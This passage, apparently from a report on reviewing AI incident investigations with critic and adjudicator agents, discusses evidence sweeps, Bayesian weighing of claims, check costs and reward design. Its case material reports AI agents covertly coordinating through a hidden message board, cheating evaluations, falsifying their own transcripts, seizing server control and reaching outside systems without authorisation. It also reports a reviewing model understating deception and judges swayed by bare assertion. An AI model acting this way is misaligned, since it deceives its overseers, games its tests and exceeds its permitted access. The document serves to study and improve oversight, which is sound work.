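
Tracing also can't show how well the agents read the transcripts they had. An analysis with over 90% of the evidence could still miss half of the important events. The investigators could have estimated the miss rate by reading a random sample of passages in full and checking whether the sweeps had flagged what they found. They read some random passages but don't report a miss rate.

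### How known answers can mislead

The investigators could test the timing of events more directly. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so they estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. They checked the estimates by hiding known times one by one and trying to recover them. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds.

Known times tend to occur close together, however, so most of the tests fell in places where estimating was easy. The largest error was about nine hours. Tests with seeded omissions can likewise overstate a critic's ability if most of the omissions are easy to find. The investigators also checked their estimates for 20 actions against the correct times from OpenAI, a source they hadn't used to make the estimates. The estimates were accurate to within a few minutes, which gives some reassurance, though the sample was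 small.

The board's storage area contained about 20 million entries, but the investigators analysed only the 1.2 million whose names began with the letters that agents used to mark messages. They set aside the other 18.8 million, then examined them with help from an OpenAI researcher. These didn't look like deliberate messages, though a sample suggested that over 90% related to cheating on the tests. The filter therefore worked for finding messages, but an investigation with a broader question would have needed to include the other entries.

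### One sweep finds what another missed

The investigators used the larger dataset to correct some of their earlier beliefs. They had thought "PHASEONE" on the message board referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. During the third visit, they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had organised much of the cheating.

The investigators also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier sweep for deception had missed this, perhaps partly because the version from the second visit asked about deceiving humans, while the agents mainly wanted to fool the scorer. The investigators came across examples while following up on that sweep, then ran a new one specifically for tampering. Further analysis found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but the new sweep had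 missed several others, including one by the agent that set up the message board.

One sweep looked for places other than the main board where agents had communicated. It found several, but missed a channel that a different sweep found while looking for attempts to delete or edit messages. The second sweep also found such attempts, but no successful ones.

Both sweeps used the same model on the same transcripts, so changing the question was enough to reveal an extra channel. This is some evidence for giving a critic a different question from the analysts' instead of having it repeat their search. It is only one example, though, and the channel probably carried little of the agents' communication.

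More questions also mean more output for people to read. The investigators had no time to use much of the analysis from the sweeps on large joint projects and on team structures, or from the final version of the one on evading security checks, so three of the twelve sweeps contributed little to the report. If one of them had revealed an important omission, the investigators might never have seen it, and they might have missed an additional critic's findings for the same reason.

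### What one investigation can establish

Nobody has a full list of what the agents did, so the investigators can't calculate recall or precision for their analysts or reviewers. They could disclose only the errors they noticed, and they expect there are others. They also didn't compare the results with those of another model or review method on the same transcripts.

The case shows that a second agent can worsen an analysis it should correct, but not how often this happens. The mistake over the draft change would be a minor concern if the second agent had been right in 50 other reviews, whereas such reviews would be harmful if the mistake was typical. The tracing results are more informative because they come from random samples, but they apply only to these datasets, so they don't show how complete the evidence is in other investigations.

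The attack was also unusually large. In an incident with one agent and a short transcript, a person could read everything and would depend much less on agents for the review. But companies will often investigate their agents with their own models, so the danger that the reviewing model will be too sympathetic isn't unique to this case. A useful next step would be to give models from other companies the same transcripts and questions, then have people who don't know which model wrote each account judge how accurately it describes the deceptive episodes.

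### Later passes over the logs

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report describes two early responses. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

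The server failed on 4 July. Staff investigated again the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The agents had first done so on 26 June, the day before the earlier alert, so the first response had apparently missed this. OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the routes the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents began building a new message board the following day.

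The second response found more but didn't fix what had gone wrong in the first. Staff had known about the message board since 27 June, and another team had seen signs of one in May, yet the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise that it existed or mattered. A critic that read only the second set of findings might have concentrated on the broken server, as the staff seem to have done, but one that read both sets might have asked why agents meant to work alone were exchanging messages.

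Anthropic's repeated reviews show why it matters to check which logs a search covers. The company began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Fortune (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest had gone undetected for about three months.

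This first review had left out another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident in them, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A critic could not have found this incident by rereading the 141,006 runs in the first review.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan selected. The search found the four known incidents again and, as SecurityWeek reports, no others of comparable or greater severity.

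The search found all four known incidents again. This is a sensible test, but the result is statistically compatible with a search that finds only 40% of such incidents. Claude was also judging the behaviour of other Claude models. Serious incidents are so rare that checking a random sample of the transcripts the first scan rejected would help little. It would be better to start from a separate record, as the METR and Redwood investigators did with the message board. If Anthropic has logs of the test environments' outgoing connections, it could look for the transcript that explains each connection to an outside system.

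## How to weigh a critic's findings

A critic's new claim is one that no primary analyst made, so any rule that rewards agreement lowers its score. Seegers and colleagues' ranking formula marked down the correct explanation of why a truck drove onto a ramp for this reason. But ignoring agreement is also risky, because new claims are less reliable than the critic's other findings.

In the invented migration incident, 10 of the blind critic's 16 claims were true, a precision of 62.5%. But the critic is meant to find what other analysts missed, and only two of its eight new claims were true, a precision of 25%.

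### What the analysts' silence is worth

Bayes' rule explains the drop, and shows when to expect it. In its simplest form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)

Before anyone compares the critic's claims with the analysts' reports, the odds that a given claim is true are 10 to 6. The analysts did not report 20% of the critic's true claims and 100% of its false ones, so if no analyst reported a claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 0.2. That gives odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%.

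The analysts' silence is much weaker evidence against a claim if they never looked at the relevant material. Suppose a claim is about the migration script, which no analyst opened. They would have been silent whether the claim was true or false, so its probability stays at the critic's usual 62.5%, assuming the critic reads scripts as reliably as it reads logs. An adjudicator should therefore start by checking the record of the analysts' tool calls to see whether any of them read the relevant evidence.

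### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between analysts supports a claim because separate analysts rarely invent the same false one. If a second analyst would repeat half of the first one's true claims and 5% of its false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by ten. But if the second analyst is a similar model that would repeat 25% of the false claims, its agreement only doubles those odds.

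In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how often unanimous answers are wrong, using a system that samples eight answers to a medical question. On one exam-based test, all eight answers agreed at once on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 13.4% of them. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The main model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and eight answers from one model are about the least independent panel possible. Still, unanimity was strong evidence that an answer was right on the easier questions, but almost no evidence on the hardest.

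Using more models helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Kohli tried to recover correct minority answers by giving more weight to the more accurate judges and by estimating each judge's error rates. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

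Searches for security flaws resemble a critic's work more closely, since one reader's discovery can be enough. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), the models together found 265 externally confirmed flaws, of which 38 (14%) were each found by only one model. Requiring a second model to find the same flaw would have discarded all 38.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case in which majority rule overrode a correct finding. An agent playing a radiologist correctly noticed enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, while agents playing a cardiologist and an internist called them normal. The coordinating agent acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant but sided with the other two because they were the majority, when it could have checked the image again.

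Agreement among analysts deserves weight when they used different evidence or methods, or when past incidents show that they make different mistakes. Four analysts who all start from the same chronology provide much less support than four who work independently. Claims that analysts disagree about are good candidates for a person to examine.

### What a check adds

Instead of counting supporters, the adjudicator can check the claim against the raw logs. Suppose this check passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A true claim is then nine times as likely to pass as a false one, so passing multiplies the odds by nine:

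1/3 × 9 = 3, or odds of 3 to 1, which is 75%

Counting gives the same result. On average, 1.8 of the critic's two true new claims pass the check, and 0.6 of its six false ones do. So 1.8 of the 2.4 passing claims, or 75%, are true. A claim that fails the check has a 3.6% chance of being true.

| What the team does with the eight new claims | True facts in the report | False statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
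| Rejects all | 12 | 0 |
| Accepts all | 14 | 6 |
| Accepts those that pass the check | 13.8 | 0.6 |

The check keeps nearly all of the benefit and removes most of the harm. A second check of the same quality would raise the probability that a claim is correct from 75% to 96%, but only if it made different mistakes from the first. Asking the same model to reread the same log line would probably produce the same mistakes.

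An easier test is to run the critic again and see whether it makes the same claim. The security company Snyk did something similar in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), running each model five times on the same code. Of the model findings that Snyk's scanner also reported, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the rest, only 14% did, and half appeared just once. But some of these may be real flaws that the scanner missed, so the test could penalise the discoveries a critic is meant to make.

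A critic often fails to repeat a true finding when it is run again. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, a single run found on average between 68% and 91% of the confirmed flaws that the same model found across two runs. A mistake can also reappear every time, like the wrong medical answers that came up eight times out of eight. Repetition is therefore a reasonable way to decide which claims to check first, but a poor substitute for checking them against the log.

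### When a check is worth its cost

Four quantities matter besides the quality of the check. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, V the value of including it in the report if it is true, L the loss from including it if it is false, and c the cost of checking. With a check that passes a share s of true claims and f of false ones, the expected benefit of checking and then following the result is:

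s × p × V − f × (1 − p) × L − c

Without a check, leaving the claim out has a benefit of zero, and reporting it has an expected benefit of p × V − (1 − p) × L. A check is worth doing when its benefit exceeds both.

The table applies the rule to claims with a 25% chance of being true. The check costs $100 and passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The values are invented.

| Claim | V | L | Report unchecked | Check first | Best choice |
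| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The timeline has an error message at the wrong minute | $200 | $400 | −$250 | −$85 | Leave it out |
| The agent's migration guide was out of date | $1,000 | $400 | −$50 | $95 | Check |
| The company must redesign its permission system | $50,000 | $20,000 | −$2,500 | $9,650 | Check |
| The same script will run on another database tonight | $50,000 | $400 | $12,200 | $11,120 | Report now, check afterwards |

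The best response to a finding changes at two levels of severity. When a false alarm costs $400, checking is worthwhile once a true claim would be worth more than about $580. Above $6,800, it is better to act before checking, because the check wrongly rejects one true claim in ten and the resulting loss outweighs the cost of a false alarm. Pausing tonight's script does little harm, while running it could delete more records. Even if the claim fails the check, a 3.6% chance of losing $50,000 remains, which is an expected loss of about $1,800, so someone should look again before restarting the script.

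In the third row, a false claim could also lead engineers to spend weeks rebuilding a system that worked. Whether to act on a severe claim before checking it therefore depends on what people would do if they believed it.

No team will know these values precisely, but rough estimates are often enough to rank the claims sensibly. If an agent could do the same check for $2, the threshold for checking a claim would fall to a value of about $140. It would not fall to zero, because the check still lets some false claims into the report.

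### New facts, objections and unexamined evidence

How a finding is checked should depend on what the critic claims. A critic that reports a new fact, such as "the script logged mismatched row counts", needs to cite the file and line. The adjudicator then opens the original log, because an extracted timeline may have dropped the line or changed its meaning. If the line is there and means what the critic says, the claim no longer loses credibility because no analyst mentioned it. If the log has expired, the claim is unresolved rather than false.

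An objection to a finding is harder to check because both sides may cite real evidence. In the migration, the analysts blame a misread instruction and the critic blames the script. The adjudicator needs to look for evidence that fits only one of these explanations. The critic's explanation becomes more likely if the script recorded the copy as complete before the agent issued the delete command, and much less likely if the agent started deleting before the script had reported anything.

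Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested this approach, mainly on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Their system merges the reasoning of several agents into a tree, finds each step where they diverge, and shows an adjudicator only the shared steps before that point and the competing next steps. They also trained the adjudicator not to favour the more popular branch. A majority vote scores zero by definition on questions where the majority is wrong and a minority is right. On those questions, their system chose the right answer 65% of the time in one set of school mathematics problems and 82% of the time in a set of competition problems.

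These results come from small models, and the second figure could be based on as few as 11 competition problems. Two accounts of an incident also don't divide as neatly as two solutions to an equation. The idea still seems sound, since the adjudicator gets a narrow question that they might be able to answer from the evidence.

Critics sometimes object that a finding is exaggerated. In the Hugging Face investigation, a second agent raised this objection to an account that already understated the attacking agent's deception. An adjudicator should require as much evidence for softening a finding as for adding one, even though a milder claim may seem more cautious.

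A notice that nobody examined something, such as "no analyst opened the migration script", is the easiest finding to verify because the tool-call record shows whether anyone did. The analysts' failure to mention the script is not evidence against the notice. A true notice may still not matter, because the unread file could be irrelevant. Teams should assign someone to read the file and treat anything they find as a new fact. Teams should also count notices separately when they measure precision, because a critic that lists 20 unread files will have 20 true claims, which could hide a poor record on facts and objections.

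### Who decides

Teams can give a critic different amounts of power, and several of these designs can work together.

| Design | What happens to a true new claim | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The critic can veto findings | Nothing, since a veto only removes | True findings disappear |
| The critic can only raise questions | It survives if someone follows it up | Questions pile up unanswered |
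| The critic must supply evidence | It enters the report if the evidence holds | Claims with no surviving evidence drop out |
| A third party decides | It depends on the adjudicator | The adjudicator shares the analysts' blind spots |
| The report includes unresolved claims as dissent | Readers see it with its evidence | Readers face a long list |

A veto is risky because models differ widely in how they use it. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes a system that looks for security flaws in firmware and chip designs, with an initial review that removes weak candidates. The review removed 47% of candidates when the system ran on Gemini 4 Argon, 71% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, although all three models had proposed similar numbers. Over three runs each, they left 35, 16 and 3 distinct issues open, respectively. Sonnet's agents used their tools much less than the others did, so they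 may have dismissed some candidates without examining them closely. The figures don't show how many of the dismissed candidates were real, but at most one of the three models can have used the best threshold.

The system also tries to produce a working demonstration of each flaw. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, an average run began with 30 candidate flaws, had nine still open after the final review, and produced a verified demonstration for 7.4 of them. Such a demonstration is very strong evidence, because an invented flaw is hard to demonstrate. The nearest equivalent in an incident review is a query that anyone can rerun, or a test of the suspected script on a copy of the database.

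A rule that findings need evidence should exempt claims that nobody can test. Gemini 4 Argon left an average of 7.7 findings per run without a verified demonstration. The reviewing agent kept an average of 6.7 of these open because it attributed the missing demonstration to limitations of the test setup. Those findings could be real or false, and deleting them would hide the uncertainty.

Third-party arbitration worked well in English breast screening, but those arbitrators were trained people looking at images. A model that judges from its own knowledge is likely to underrate a critic more accurate than itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. It accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers that didn't. An adjudicator that checks cited logs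 should be less prone to this error, because it doesn't need to have the right answer beforehand.

Recording dissent preserves claims that no check can settle and guards against false consensus. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked inside four models whose agents had given in to a unanimous majority. In three of them, some agents still internally represented the premise they had stopped stating. It is unclear what this implies for incident review, but final answers may hide a useful disagreement, which is a reason to save each reader's findings before any discussion.

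One workable approach is to require evidence for any new fact the critic reports, create a task to read any material it flags as unread, and send its objections to an adjudicator. If a claim is still unresolved but would matter a lot if true, the report can include it with the evidence on each side and what would settle it.

### Model judges give way to pressure

An adjudicator has to be willing to change its mind. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a bad judge, who either never yields to a good argument or always agrees with the latest one. Language models tend to agree with the latest argument.

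Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions, then challenged each with a conflicting answer from another model. In about half of the cases, the model's original answer was right, so it should have rejected the challenge. In one condition, the challenge came as a follow-up message from a user. In another, the model saw its own answer and the challenge together and had to choose the more accurate one.

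The first two columns of figures below are averages over the eight models. The last column applies those averages to a new claim with a 25% chance of being true, treating the model's acceptance as the check.

| How the challenge arrived | Right challenges accepted | Wrong challenges accepted | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side by side with the original answer | 56% | 31% | 37% |
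| Follow-up with full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 33% |
| Follow-up with only an answer, in neutral wording | 32% | 16% | 39% |
| Follow-up saying "The answer should be" that option | 93% | 76% | 29% |

None of these figures comes close to the 75% from the hypothetical log check. The bare assertion was by far the most persuasive, but an adjudicator can learn almost nothing from its acceptance. Side-by-side judging gave the largest net gain in correct answers. The neutral follow-up has a slightly higher figure in the last column only because the models rejected most challenges, including two-thirds of the correct ones.

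The models responded somewhat to the quality of the reasoning. When they accepted a fully argued challenge, another model usually rated the challenge's reasoning above the original's, and when they rejected one, the original tended to score higher. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and each was judging a challenge to its own answer. A separate adjudicator that can check the logs may do better.

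Newer models have the same weakness. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on judgments such as whether a request was harmful or whether a person had written a text. Edits that added no new information, such as repeating the task, adding random characters to the instructions or swapping the order of two arguments, changed 2% to 9% of verdicts on average. A false statement that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 32% of yes-or-no verdicts, the largest immediate effect of any tactic. After another model had argued against the verdict for ten rounds, 55% of yes-or-no verdicts had changed.

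With the scripted tactics, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the correct answer, and with the arguing model 70% did. Chance would explain part of this, because if a judge starts out right 60% of the time, 60% of random changes will be for the worse. The figures therefore suggest that the pressure carried little or no information about the truth, which is still a problem for an adjudicator.

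The Meta researchers chose borderline cases, which raises the share of verdicts that changed. On an ordinary sample from one of the tests, that share was 5 to 13 percentage points lower for the scripted tactics, but the arguing model did about as well as it had on the borderline cases. The study had no human comparison, most of the judges ran without extended reasoning, and the judges had no new evidence to consult. Raj and colleagues' results suggest that the lack of new evidence matters, because telling a model to challenge its diagnosis helped when unread logs remained and hurt when there was little left to read.

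An adjudicator should therefore see the finding and the critic's claim side by side in a fresh session, with the evidence for both. It shouldn't see how many agents support each one, since appeals to consensus are so effective. The critic should get one chance to make its case and return only if it has new evidence. In the Meta results, how evenly the nine models split at the outset was a better predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure than repeating the question. A team could therefore also use a panel of judges to identify evenly split cases and send them to a person.

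### Keeping a critic's record

A team has to measure the numbers for the calculations above itself. It might remove one fact from each of 40 finished reports, mix them with 40 unaltered ones without telling the critic which are which, and count how often the critic names the missing fact and how often it complains about the unaltered reports. The share of missing facts it names is an upper estimate of how much a report-reading critic will notice in real reviews. A person should read the complaints about unaltered reports, since some may be right. The team must restore the removed facts before anyone uses the reports.

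A team can test the adjudicator the same way, by putting known true and known false claims into its queue. Past claims that turned out to be wrong are a good source of plausible false ones. If the adjudicator accepts 45 of 50 true claims and 5 of 50 false ones, its estimated acceptance rates are 90% and 10%. The actual rates could still be as bad as 78% and 22% or as good as 97% and 3%, so a new claim that passes has roughly a 55% to 90% chance of being true, rather than exactly 75%.

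A team needs a log of every claim the critic makes, because seeded tests don't show how often its new claims are right. For each claim, the log needs to include the type, the evidence cited, whether any analyst had read that evidence, the decision on the claim and what people learned later. If the log also includes a confidence score, as Slack's credibility scale would provide, the team can check whether claims scored 0.8 are true about 80% of the time.

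A log of accepted claims alone is misleading because it omits true claims that the adjudicator rejected. *PROBE* (2026), which measures how well coding agents find bugs, uses a method that would also suit a critic. A panel reviews 100 findings from a run and confirms each one, rejects it or abstains. Precision is the share of decided findings that the panel confirmed. The researcher also graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and confirmed 103, all of which the panel had also confirmed. That suggests the panel rarely rejects real bugs, though it may still accept some false ones.

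A team needs a large enough sample of claims to estimate a critic's long-run precision. If two of eight claims are true, the team learns little, but if 25 of 100 are true, the precision is probably between 17% and 35%. At eight new claims per incident, collecting 100 would take about 12 incidents. The team should also start a new log when the critic's model or prompt changes, or at least mark the date of the change.

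### How rewards produce padding

If a critic earns a point for each accepted claim and loses nothing for a rejected one, it scores best by reporting every suspicion, however unlikely. The adjudicator then pays to check them all. In the migration, checking eight new claims at $100 each costs $800 and yields 1.8 true claims on average, or about $440 per true claim. If the critic adds 24 more claims, all false, checking costs $3,200 for the same 1.8 true claims, or about $1,800 each. The report also becomes less reliable, because the check now lets through an average of three false claims instead of 0.6. The chance that a claim is true after passing falls from 75% to 37.5%.

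A penalty for false claims can prevent this. If a true claim earns one point and a false one loses k points, reporting a claim raises the critic's expected score only when the claim's probability of being true exceeds k / (1 + k). With no penalty, the threshold is zero. A penalty of a third of a point sets it at 25%, and a penalty of one point sets it at 50%. The penalty should be lower for severe claims, which a team would want to hear about even if the chance of their being true is small, and higher for trivial ones. If the penalty is too high for all claims, the critic learns to report nothing.

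Prompts can create the same problem without any training. A critic told to return exactly five problems must invent some if it has found only two. A maximum is safer than a quota, provided the critic can put further claims in a separate file for later sampling.

The basis for a critic's reward matters as much as the reward's size. If a critic earns points whenever a model adjudicator accepts its claim, it can earn them by being persuasive. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, a bare assertion persuaded the models more often than a full argument did. Rewards should depend on whether a claim holds up when checked against the logs. It is probably safest to give no reward for claims that nobody can settle.
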